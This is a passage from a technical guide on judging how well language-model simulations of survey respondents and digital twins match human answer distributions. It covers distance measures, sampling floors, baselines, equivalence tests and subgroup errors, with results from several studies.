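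The Wasserstein and Hellinger distances are only asymptotically proper, meaning the true distribution is guaranteed to score best on average only as the number of observations grows without limit. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there is only one observation, the Wasserstein distance averages 1/3 for the true distribution and 1/4, a better score, for a simulation that always predicts the midpoint. In computer experiments by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, simulations that were too narrow still had an advantage with up to 25 observations.

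On a five-point scale, it takes fewer human answers to reduce the problem. The next table gives the average Wasserstein distance when the analyst compares each simulation with several human answers at once. The "slightly narrow" simulation assigns 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% to the five options.

| Human answers per comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
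| Slightly narrow | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Collapsed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Once there are three human answers, the collapsed simulation no longer scores better than the perfect one, but the slightly narrow one still does with five. The Cramér distance ranks all three correctly at every sample size. With n human answers, it averages 0.60/n for the perfect simulation, 0.01 more for the slightly narrow one and 0.20 more for the collapsed one.

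A Wasserstein distance between two pooled distributions of several hundred answers is fairly safe, but it is risky to compute the distance for each person, or for groups of a few people, and then average the results.

It also arises in training, where a developer adjusts a model to reduce its distance from small batches of data. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, prove that minimising the Wasserstein distance to samples can produce a model with no variety, even when the true outcomes vary. They also trained a neural network to predict the year a song was written. Training on the Cramér distance gave better predictions than training on the Wasserstein distance, even when they judged the results by the Wasserstein distance.

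### Accuracy when a person could have answered differently

Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure because people don't have one fixed answer to an opinion question. The same person might choose differently on another day, so a recorded answer is one draw from that person's distribution of possible answers. The more evenly a person's probabilities are spread over the options, the less one answer reveals about them.

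Accuracy here is the share of recorded answers that match the model's most probable option. The perfect and collapsed simulations both score 40%, because 3 is the most probable option in both. Wang and colleagues also describe cases where accuracy ranks a worse model first. If a person gives an unlikely answer, a model that put all its probability on that answer scores higher than one that matched the person's true probabilities.

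Such accidents average out over many answers, since no model can have a higher expected accuracy than one that knows the true probabilities. But real simulations are imperfect, and accuracy can rank them wrongly even with unlimited data. Suppose a simulation gives the five options 10%, 33%, 32%, 15% and 10%. Its most probable option is 2, so its accuracy is 20%, half that of the collapsed simulation. Yet its total variation distance from the human distribution is 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the collapsed one.

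To measure each person's own distribution over answers, Wang and colleagues built a dataset called SubjSim. They recruited 193 people, who answered 30 questions about themselves and then 100 opinion questions from surveys such as the World Values Survey. For each opinion question, participants divided 10 to 20 balls among the options to show how likely they were to choose each, rather than choosing just one. This produced 19,300 distributions, one for each person and opinion question.

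The team then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 165 of the participants and tested it on the other 28. The training data recorded only the option to which each person had given the most balls. The team's method, SALT, replaces this single answer with the shares of answers among people with similar profiles, and includes more people where the model is less certain.

| Training method | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler |
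|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 4.280 |
| Single answers | 0.395 | 1.287 |
| Shares among everyone who answered the question | 0.307 | 0.388 |
| Shares among similar people (SALT) | 0.272 | 0.288 |

Most of the improvement over training on single answers comes from training on shares, and choosing similar people adds a smaller gain. SALT's advantage was largest on questions where people divided their balls evenly, but training on single answers gave a smaller total variation distance on the third of questions with the most clear-cut answers.

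These results support training on distributions, but they don't measure how often accuracy picks the wrong model, because the team compared the trained models only by their distances. The test used new people but the same 100 questions as the training, so it doesn't show how well the method works for new questions. All the questions have unordered options, and most participants were young and university-educated. People also divide the balls according to how they think they would answer, which may differ from how they would answer if asked repeatedly. Wang and colleagues used balls because repeated questioning would influence the answers.

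### Language models against simple predictions

An accuracy figure also needs a comparison with predictions that require no language model. Chen and colleagues make this comparison in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, which tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They gave each model a person's demographic traits and asked it either to pick one answer or to state a percentage for each option.

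The main baseline was a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with the same traits. The team built it from half of the survey participants and tested it on the other half. The results table covers the two models that always gave usable output. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the pooled predictions with the human distribution for each question.

| Prediction | US accuracy | US divergence | World accuracy | World divergence |
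|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.589 | – | 0.388 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one answer | 0.563 | 0.082 | 0.236 | 0.274 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, percentages | 0.589 | 0.017 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Llama 70B, one answer | 0.569 | 0.072 | 0.249 | 0.293 |
| Llama 70B, percentages | 0.582 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.046 |

No language model beat the lookup table in either survey. A logistic regression did even better than the table on the US questions, with an accuracy of 0.622. However, both baselines need real answers to the same question, which an analyst with a new question doesn't have. The study therefore shows that language models add little information about individuals when such answers already exist.

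Asking for percentages made the group distributions much more realistic, while accuracy changed far less. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the US questions, the divergence fell from 0.090 to 0.011, but accuracy went from 0.587 to 0.583. Accuracy alone would have given no reason to prefer percentages. Asking for percentages is less practical with weaker models, however. Llama 8B gave unusable output for 57% of the US predictions and 85% of the international ones.

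To give credit for near misses, Chen and colleagues also computed an earth mover's distance between each person's predicted distribution and actual answer. This is the measure that gave 1.20 to the perfect simulation and 0.80 to the collapsed one. On the World Values Survey, Sonnet's distance was 2.22, compared with 2.02 for the lookup table. Part of that difference could come from how spread out the predictions were rather than how well they fitted the people.

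The study's two proper scores don't have this flaw, and they also show that the models don't beat the lookup table. Sonnet's logarithmic score, or log-loss (lower is better), was slightly worse than the table's, at 1.88 against 1.85 on the World Values Survey and 0.84 against 0.81 on the US questions. Its Brier score, where lower is also better, was 0.81 against 0.74 on the World Values Survey and 0.52 against 0.50 on the US questions.

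### Accuracy, correlation and spread in digital twins

Digital twins should do better than personas with a few demographic traits, because the model receives much more information about each person. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to simulate people based on their answers to 500 earlier questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins.

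They divided the average absolute difference between a person's answer and their twin's by the range of the scale, and defined accuracy as 1 minus the result. This is the Wasserstein distance to a single answer in another form, so it has the same flaw. In the five-point example, accuracy is 0.70 for the perfect simulation, 0.80 for the collapsed one and 0.64 for random answers.

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Synthetic Personalities* that GPT-4.1 reached 0.746 with only demographic traits and 0.734 with no personal information. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers were less spread out than the humans'.

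Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between people's and twins' answers to each question, which shows whether the twins of people with high answers also give high answers. A collapsed simulation can't score well because its answers don't vary. The average correlation was only 0.197, but personal information clearly raised it. For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic traits to 0.555 with the full data, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. A conventional machine-learning model would have needed real answers from about 180 participants in each new study to match the twins' correlation.

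Studies differ in how they compute correlation. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes the correlation across people on one question from the correlation across questions within one person. Correlation across questions can be high even if a simulation produces the same set of answers for every person, because most people agree more with some statements than with others. Correlation across people is unaffected by errors in the mean and spread of the simulated answers, so an analyst needs to check the mean and spread separately.

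Kinzinger and Hartmann tested twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, using three open models and 183 questions that the models had not seen. The highest accuracy (78.8%) and the highest correlation (0.590) came from different models. One model still had an accuracy of about 65% when given no personal information, but its correlation was zero. The spread of the simulated answers was much closer to the human level than in the study by Peng and colleagues. The average ratio of simulated to human standard deviations was 0.99 for Qwen 3, 0.88 for Gemma 4 and 1.07 for Ministral 3.

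Accuracy and spread sometimes moved in opposite directions. When Kinzinger and Hartmann gave Gemma a person's past answers word for word instead of a written summary of them, accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points and the correlation hardly changed, but the ratio of standard deviations fell from 0.91 to 0.85.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides a clearer case. Its 1,052 participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations that relied on prompts alone were off by 0.27 to 0.29. A model with additional training on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

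More accurate predictions can also produce better distributions when the gain comes from real knowledge about people. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated participants' answers to the General Social Survey. Adding interviews and other survey answers to the demographic traits made the simulations more accurate and raised the ratio of standard deviations from 0.70 to 0.87. It also reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the pooled distributions from 0.31 to 0.16 steps. Park and colleagues still warn that accurate predictions of individuals don't guarantee a realistic population.

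### Dividing accuracy by test–retest agreement

People don't always give the same answers when asked again, so many studies of digital twins divide the simulation's accuracy by the accuracy of a retest. Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, which gave the retest accuracy of 79.5%. Peng and colleagues cite a retest accuracy of 0.817 for their panel, although it comes from different tasks. The table shows how this division changes both sets of results.

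| Prediction | Park, accuracy | Park, divided by retest | Peng, accuracy | Peng, divided by retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35.0% | 44% | 62.9% | 77% |
| No personal information | 59.3% | 75% | 73.4% | 90% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% | 74.6% | 91% |
| Richest information | 72.8% | 92% | 74.8% | 92% |

Park and colleagues represent "no personal information" by giving everyone the most common answer in the sample, while Peng and colleagues use a language model with an empty persona.

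The richest simulations in the studies by Park and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues both reach 92%. But Park's simulation covers 67% of the distance between knowing nothing about a person and matching the retest, while Peng's covers only 17%. Dividing by the retest score raises every number, including those for useless predictions, and leaves out the baseline a reader needs to interpret the result.

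The retest isn't a true upper limit either, because a simulation with no variety can exceed it. Suppose a person answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers agree 68% of the time (0.80² + 0.20²), but a simulation that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, which becomes 118% when divided by the retest rate. Reporting the raw accuracy beside both the retest and the most common answer, as Park and colleagues do, makes such a result easier to recognise.

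## Deciding whether a distance is small enough

A Cramér distance of 0.01 can be judged only by comparing it with other distances, such as the distance that chance alone produces or the distance between a simple guess and the real responses. Two random samples of 100 people from the same town often differ by more than 0.01, while two samples of 10,000 almost never do.

### The sampling floor

The sampling floor is the distance expected between two independent samples of the same population. Even a perfect simulation would show it.

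For the Cramér distance, the floor follows from the variance of a sample share. If a share F(k) of the population chooses option k or lower, the same share among n people varies around F(k) with a variance of F(k)(1 − F(k))/n. A second sample of m people adds F(k)(1 − F(k))/m. Both samples have the same expected share, so the expected squared gap between them is the sum of the two variances. Adding up the cut points gives

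expected distance = Σ F(k)(1 − F(k)) × (1/n + 1/m)

When 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose options 1 to 5, the sum is 0.60, which is also the entropy of the ranked probability score. In Simulation A, a tenth of the respondents answer 4 instead of 3, so the true distance is 0.01. The table shows the distances an analyst would measure.

| Answers on each side | Perfect simulation, average | Perfect simulation, exceeded 1 time in 20 | Simulation A, average |
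|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0033 | 0.0112 |

With 100 answers on each side, A looks like a slightly unlucky perfect simulation. With 1,000, its error is plain.

Generating more simulated answers lowers only the 1/m part of the floor. If the model states percentages, its side has no sampling noise and the floor is 0.60/n. For a weighted survey, n should be the effective sample size. In their comparison with lookup tables, Chen and colleagues kept the 1/n part small by estimating the human distributions from everyone in the survey, even though they ran the models on only about 100 people per question.

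An analyst can also subtract the floor. The unbiased correction is Σ F(k)(1 − F(k))/(n − 1), computed from the human sample, plus the same expression computed from the simulated sample with m − 1 in place of n − 1. For A with 100 answers on each side, this lowers the average distance from 0.022 to the true value, 0.010. The correction removes the average effect of chance but not the scatter, so a perfect simulation's corrected distance on a single question would still typically be about 0.011 above or below zero. Averaging over 50 questions would shrink the scatter to about 0.0015 if the questions were independent, but it shrinks less in practice because the same people answer all of them. Negative results have to stay in the average because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

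Total variation distance also has a floor, about 0.107 with 100 answers on each side and 0.034 with 1,000, but subtracting it from the measured distance doesn't give the true distance. A's true distance is 0.10, and with 100 answers on each side the measured distance averages 0.16. Subtracting the floor would leave about 0.05, half the true distance.

### Split-half human references

Analysts can estimate the distance that sampling noise alone produces on any measure by splitting the human participants at random into two halves and computing the distance between them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) did this for 15 waves of a Pew Research Center panel in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*. The average total variation distance between halves was 0.079 for groups defined by one trait (such as Black Americans), 0.120 for two traits and 0.147 for three. These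 values were within 2% of what sampling theory predicts. The eight models' errors were roughly 1.8 to 4 times as large as the distances between halves.

Comparing split halves makes the floor too high, because each half contains only half the people. These models produced percentages for how 1,000 hypothetical respondents would answer, so the floor should be the distance between a perfect set of percentages and the whole human group, which is about half the distance between two halves. The models were therefore further from a perfect result than the ratios suggest.

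Ignoring the floor can produce false findings. In the raw data, rare combinations such as Republican atheists seemed the hardest to simulate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 0.099 of the 0.277 error for that group to the small number of real Republican atheists in the survey. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups, and across all groups, rare combinations no longer seemed harder to simulate.

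Split halves also work for other measures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares average ratings across societies, keeping each participant in the same half for every scenario. The average ceiling on the correlation with the human ratings was 0.90, so a model with a correlation of 0.80 would be about 0.10 below the best achievable result, rather than 0.20.

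### Simple baselines

A simulation whose distance is far above the sampling floor can still be useful if it is more accurate than what the analyst could have guessed without it. The next table compares the earlier simulations with two guesses that ignore the question's content. One gives every option 20%, and the other is bell-shaped, with 7%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 7%. The last column divides 0.60 by the Cramér distance to give the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be, on average, as close to the population's as the prediction is.

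| Prediction | Total variation | Cramér distance | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.20 | 0.04 | 15 |
| Bell-shaped guess | 0.08 | 0.002 | 300 |
| A: 0.10 moves from 3 to 4 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 60 |
| B: 0.10 moves from 1 to 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 15 |
| C: 0.40 moves from 3 to 4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 4 |
| Everyone answers 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |

The bell-shaped guess comes closest because the human responses in this invented example happen to be bell-shaped. It would do badly on a question that splits people between the two ends of the scale. An analyst should therefore compare averages over many questions and include more than one baseline. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) recommends three to five statistical baselines, because a ranking of only language models can hide the fact that they all do worse than a statistical baseline.

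A natural baseline for a subgroup is the answers of the whole population. In the Pew data, the answers of men or women differed from those of the whole sample by an average of 0.039 in total variation, and those of religious groups, the most distinctive, by 0.088. Using the national answers for every group defined by a single trait would give an average error below 0.09. GPT-4o-mini's average error was 0.212, or 0.168 after Rennard and Xypolopoulos allowed for its excess refusals. The simulation was therefore less accurate than the national answers, though those are available only if somebody has already asked the question.

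The right baseline also depends on the claim. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compares simulated answers under 12 promotional conditions with three baselines calculated from human data alone. The baselines use different information, so their performance depends on whether the analyst compares averages, the pattern across promotions or whole distributions.

### SimBench and newer scores

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, built a baseline into the score itself. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. One part has 7,167 test cases about each dataset's participants as a whole. The other has 6,343 about groups with a particular trait, taken from five large surveys. The basic formula is

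score = 100 × (1 − TV(human, simulated) / TV(human, uniform))

A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse than a uniform guess scores below 0. In the five-point example, A and B both score 50, C scores −100, and the simulation in which everyone answers 3 scores −200. The formula would divide by zero if the human answers were evenly spread, so the benchmark divides by the average distance across the whole dataset instead.

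Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. They read next-token probabilities from base models and asked instruction-tuned models for percentages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason for longer did not help. Instruction tuning improved predictions where people largely agree but worsened them where people are divided.

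A score of 40.80 means that the model removed about 41% of the uniform guess's error. The score ignores the sampling floor, so even a perfect model would score below 100. In the five-point example, it would score about 67 against 100 human answers and 89 against 1,000. Most of the benchmark's datasets are large, which limits the problem. The uniform guess is also easy to beat on questions where nearly everyone agrees. Total variation ignores the order of the options, so B scores 50 here even though its Cramér distance is no better than the uniform guess's.

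A score can place a distance on a scale from a baseline to the sampling floor, which is the distance expected between two human samples of the same size. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated economic games in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. Their scale sets 0 at an uninformed reference and 100 at the sampling floor, so a perfect simulation can reach 100 on average.

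The models SimBench tested are now old, and results on other benchmarks suggest that newer general-purpose models are not necessarily better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a model trained on 63 social science studies and tested on 15 others. Its average error on response distributions was 0.0755, compared with 0.1248 to 0.1638 for the models without this training. The three frontier models among them had larger errors than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the smaller model that Chiron builds on. In one study, all three gave the same answer every time within each condition. These errors are measured on a different scale and on different studies, so they can't be converted into SimBench scores.

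### Tests of "no difference"

A statistical test seems to give a clearer answer than a distance score. In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) argue that the choice of distance is arbitrary and that nobody can say objectively which values are large. They propose testing whether the human and simulated answers could have come from the same distribution.

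For its main test, the team pools all the answers to a question, shuffles them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the difference between the groups with a chi-squared statistic. It repeats this many times. If the real difference exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the team rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same. As a check, it also uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

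Hong and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on 498 contentious questions. In every demographic group, the shuffling test rejected at least 75% of the questions. Rejections were most common where human answers varied most.

This approach is weak because its verdict depends on the number of answers as much as on the simulation. On a five-option question, the chi-squared test rejects when its statistic exceeds about 9.5. For simulation A, the statistic averages 7.4 with 100 answers on each side, so A usually passes. With 1,000 it averages 38, and A fails. With 100,000, a simulation that was off by a single percentage point would fail just as clearly, although hardly anyone would care about an error that small. Simulation B turns a tenth of the population from strong opponents into strong supporters, but with 20 answers on each side its statistic averages only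 about 5.7, so B usually passes.

A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence of a match, and an analyst could get one by generating few simulated answers. Comparing rejection rates between groups is also risky, because the test detects smaller errors in larger groups.

### Equivalence margins

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, so the simulation passes only if the data rule out an error larger than a chosen margin. The analyst sets this margin beforehand as the largest acceptable error. The standard method, two one-sided tests, tests separately whether the error is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper limit. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the error lies entirely between these limits. For a distance, which can't be negative, only the upper limit matters.

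Suppose 30% of people agree with a statement and the acceptable error is five percentage points. With 100 human answers, the margin of sampling error is 7.5 points on either side of the estimate, so no simulation can pass. With 1,000 answers, the margin is 2.4 points, so a model that states a percentage directly passes if that percentage is within 2.6 points of the human sample's. A small sample now makes a simulation more likely to fail instead of pass, and a large sample no longer makes it fail because of a trivial error.

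The margin should depend on the intended use. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests 0.05 standard deviations for the effect of an experiment. This is very demanding, because with two equal groups the human experiment would need more than 2,100 people per group before any simulation could pass. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) derives the margin from how much human annotators disagree when labelling data. For surveys, the counterpart might be the difference between the results two good pollsters get when they ask the same question. The sampling floor would be a poor margin because it grows as the human sample shrinks, so the test would be easier to pass with less human data.

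Passing an equivalence test can still mean little. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, 58 predictions passed. For 42 of these (72%), a prediction of "no effect" would also have passed, because the human effect was small.

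The other 16 passes are evidence that GPT-4 predicted something, since a model that didn't respond to the experiments at all would be expected to achieve only 1.58 of them. Shao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, which passed three equivalence tests on people's intentions, but a prediction of no effect passed all three too. On a related measure of beliefs, Claude's answers shifted by 0.065 standard deviations and the humans' by 0.351.

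These tests concern experimental effects rather than response distributions, but the same check works for both. Before running any simulation, an analyst can run the equivalence test on a simple baseline, such as a bell-shaped guess. If the baseline passes, the margin is too wide for a pass to show that the model captures anything specific to the question.

### How many people a simulation is worth

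An analyst who knows only that a model passed or failed on old questions can't tell how far to trust its answer to a new one. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a method that puts a confidence interval around a simulated result, wide enough to allow for the model's errors.

The usual confidence interval fails because it shrinks as the number of simulated answers grows. Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement, but 60% of the model's simulated respondents do. With a handful of simulated answers, the interval is wide and probably includes 40%, but with thousands it narrows around 60% and excludes the true value. The solution is to limit the number of simulated answers.

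The method finds this limit from similar questions that real people have already answered:

1. For each of these questions, the analyst collects many simulated answers.
2. The analyst computes an interval from the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, widening each by a fixed factor.
3. For each number of answers, the analyst counts how often the interval misses the human average.
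4. The limit is the largest number at which the misses stay at or below half the permitted rate, provided that they also do so for every smaller number. For a 95% interval, this means 2.5% of the questions.
5. For a new question, the analyst uses only that many simulated answers.

The permitted rate is halved because the human average is an estimate, which can fall inside the interval by luck when the true average is outside it.

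The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, because a worse model gets a wider interval. With m earlier questions, the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least about 95% minus √(2/m). For 231 questions, this lower bound is only 86%, though in the experiments the rate of misses was close to or below the target. The guarantee is an average over questions from the same pool, so it doesn't apply if an analyst calibrates on political questions and then asks about a new product.

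Dividing the limit by the widening factor estimates how many real people would be as informative as the model. Of the eight models that Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o did best on 385 opinion questions, where it was as informative as about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, every model was as informative as about 20 students or fewer. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided question, so a silicon sample of 10,000 would look far more precise than it is. These figures are averages and would differ for newer models. The method can also produce joint confidence regions for the shares of all the options.

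### Whether the errors change the decision

A distance can be small by all these standards and still lead to the wrong choice. *Posterior Twins* (2026) distinguishes business decisions that require only the most common answer (picking a winner) from those that require the whole distribution (forecasting, pricing and judging risk).

*RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures to keep these purposes apart. Two concern the ranking of the options. The first checks whether the simulation finds the most popular option, and the second measures how well its full ranking correlates with the human one. The other two are total variation and a chi-squared test of homogeneity, which is a test of "no difference". The first measure treats the top two options as tied, and accepts either, if their confidence intervals overlap when the human answers are resampled.

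The Amazon team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as 1,000 personas from each of three sources: participants in social science studies, film critics on Rotten Tomatoes, and online shoppers. They compared the results with a bell-shaped baseline on the General Social Survey and two Pew surveys, one about family and relationships and one about politics.

| Survey | Prediction | Total variation | Wasserstein | Correct winner | Passes homogeneity test |
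|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | Study participants | 0.31 | 0.38 | 70% | 3% |
| | Film critics | 0.38 | 0.55 | 67% | 0% |
| | Online shoppers | 0.34 | 0.49 | 77% | 2% |
| | Bell-shaped guess | 0.25 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% |
| Pew, family | Study participants | 0.57 | 1.10 | 35% | 0% |
| | Film critics | 0.66 | 1.33 | 27% | 0% |
| | Online shoppers | 0.49 | 0.91 | 48% | 2% |
| | Bell-shaped guess | 0.38 | 0.69 | 39% | 0% |
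| Pew, politics | Study participants | 0.28 | 0.35 | 65% | 0% |
| | Film critics | 0.46 | 0.70 | 49% | 0% |
| | Online shoppers | 0.45 | 0.64 | 58% | 0% |
| | Bell-shaped guess | 0.31 | 0.57 | 36% | 0% |

On total variation, the bell-shaped guess beat every persona source in the General Social Survey and the family survey, but the study participants did slightly better than the guess in the politics survey. Of the three differences between the guess and the study participants, only the one in the family survey was statistically significant. In a fourth survey, about food and medicine, the online shoppers scored 0.33, slightly better than the guess's 0.36.

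The personas were much better than the guess at identifying the most popular answer, except in the family survey. Their distributions were poor mainly because they agreed with each other too much. When asked about spending on the problems of big cities, 58% of people chose the most popular answer, compared with 98% of the personas. The team's temperature setting of 0 encouraged this, because it makes the model give its most likely answer every time. Film critics and online shoppers are also unlikely to mirror the US public.

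Łajewska and colleagues also computed SimBench-style scores, which were negative for eight of the nine combinations of survey and persona source. An older Claude model scored 40.80 on SimBench itself, but it stated percentages rather than giving one answer per persona. The questions differed too, so we can't attribute the gap to the method alone.

Almost nothing passed the homogeneity test here, so it could not distinguish the personas from a guess that ignores the question. A test of "no difference" would be expected to reject almost everything when each question has thousands of human answers.

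A simulation can reverse which answer is more popular even when the distance is small. One question in the family survey asked which of two statements was closer to the respondent's view. Among people, 53% chose the first and 46% the second. Among the personas, 45% chose the first and 54% the second. The total variation distance was only 0.08.

A simulation can reverse the order of two options only if it moves at least half of the leader's margin from one to the other. If the total variation distance is less than half the human lead, the simulated winner must be correct. Here the lead was seven points, so only a distance below 0.035 would have guaranteed the correct winner. No single cut-off for total variation can work for every question, because the lead differs from one question to the next.

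The problem persisted when the team reproduced the simulator of Cao and colleagues, which is trained to match response distributions in the World Values Survey. Training cut the average total variation distance from 0.50 to 0.26 and raised the share of questions with the correct winner from 37% to 54%. But among the questions whose distance improved, 45.9% still had the wrong winner. On 21.4% of all questions, the distance was below 0.3 but the winner was wrong.

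### Measuring the quality of the decision directly

When an analyst knows exactly what decision will follow, they can judge the simulation by how good a decision it leads to. Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SAA*, choose the action that would work best if the simulated distribution were true, then calculate how well it works under the real one. They divide this result by that of the best possible action, which gives a score of up to 1 when the results are profits or benefits. To rule out lucky guesses, they vary the circumstances, such as the cost of a product, and report both the average and the worst score.

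In one task, a restaurant with limited space has to decide which of ten kinds of sushi to offer. Researchers used real preferences from 600 people in Japan and had GPT-4o produce rankings. The model's rankings consistently led to better decisions than random ones did. Yet the random rankings had the smallest Wasserstein distance from the real ones, perhaps because they were more varied. An analyst who chose the method with the smallest distance would therefore have made worse decisions.

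In a second task, a shop must decide how many pairs of trousers to stock. The comparison used sales data for 300 products, and the baseline was the pooled demand for all of them. The baseline did better than the models on the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, but worse on the Wasserstein distance. The models and the baseline led to about equally good decisions on average, but the models' decisions were clearly better in the worst case, which could not have been worked out from either distance alone.

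A simulation can also support good decisions without matching individuals. When GPT-4o simulated a particular participant's ranking of the sushi, the result was about as far from that person's real ranking (0.367) as from a random participant's (0.369). But giving the model personas still led to the best decisions of any prompting method. Baek and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of tastes the personas produced.

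The result of scoring a decision applies only to that decision. A distribution that is good enough to choose a menu may be useless for setting prices. A comparison with real people is also still necessary. In the sushi task, only some of the model's methods led to better decisions than the rankings of just 15 real people, so a restaurant that can ask 15 customers may have little need for a simulation.

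## Checking whether subgroups are simulated correctly

A simulation can match a whole population's answers while misrepresenting every group in it, because errors in different groups can cancel out. In this invented example, two equally sized parties answer a five-point item, and each party's distribution of answers is the mirror image of the other's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
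| Party X, humans | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 3.8 |
| Party X, simulated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.2 |
| Party Y, humans | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Party Y, simulated | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.8 |
| Everyone, humans | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Everyone, simulated | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.0 |

The pooled distributions are identical, so any distance between them is zero. Within each party, however, the Cramér distance is 0.05. Among real respondents, 15% of each party's members take the other party's side, but no simulated member does. The gap between the party means grows from 1.6 to 2.4 steps. A campaign that relied on this simulation would see no reason to talk to the other party's voters, although 15% of them already agree with it.

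### What a pooled distance can rule out

A short proof shows that the pooled Cramér distance is never larger than the weighted average of the group distances. Let w_g be group g's share of the population, and let Δ_g(k) be the simulated minus the human share of that group who choose option k or lower. The pooled error at this cut point is the weighted average of the group errors, Σ w_g Δ_g(k). The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, because the difference between them is a variance:

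Σ w_g Δ_g(k)² − (Σ w_g Δ_g(k))² = variance of Δ_g(k) across groups ≥ 0

Adding up the cut points gives

pooled distance ≤ Σ w_g × (distance in group g)

The difference between the two sides is the error that cancels out. In the example, all of the error cancels. None cancels if every group has the same error at every cut point.

At least one group's distance must therefore be at least as large as the pooled distance, but every group's distance can be large even when the pooled distance is small. The same inequality holds for total variation and the Wasserstein distance, because positive and negative errors can cancel there too.

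The proof assumes that each group has the same share of the simulated and the human sample. If a simulation contains too many renters, its pooled answers can be wrong even when renters' and owners' answers are each right. Conversely, *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that personas with exactly the right mix of sexes, ages and regions still give biased estimates if the answers within those groups are wrong. The analyst can separate the two kinds of error by first weighting the simulated groups to match their shares of the human sample.

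### Errors within groups and between them

The most direct check is to compute the distance for each group separately. Each distance needs to be compared with the sampling floor for a group of that size and with a simple baseline, such as giving every group the whole population's answers. In the example, this baseline has a Cramér distance of 0.17 in each party, so the simulation's 0.05 is an improvement, even though it caricatures both parties.

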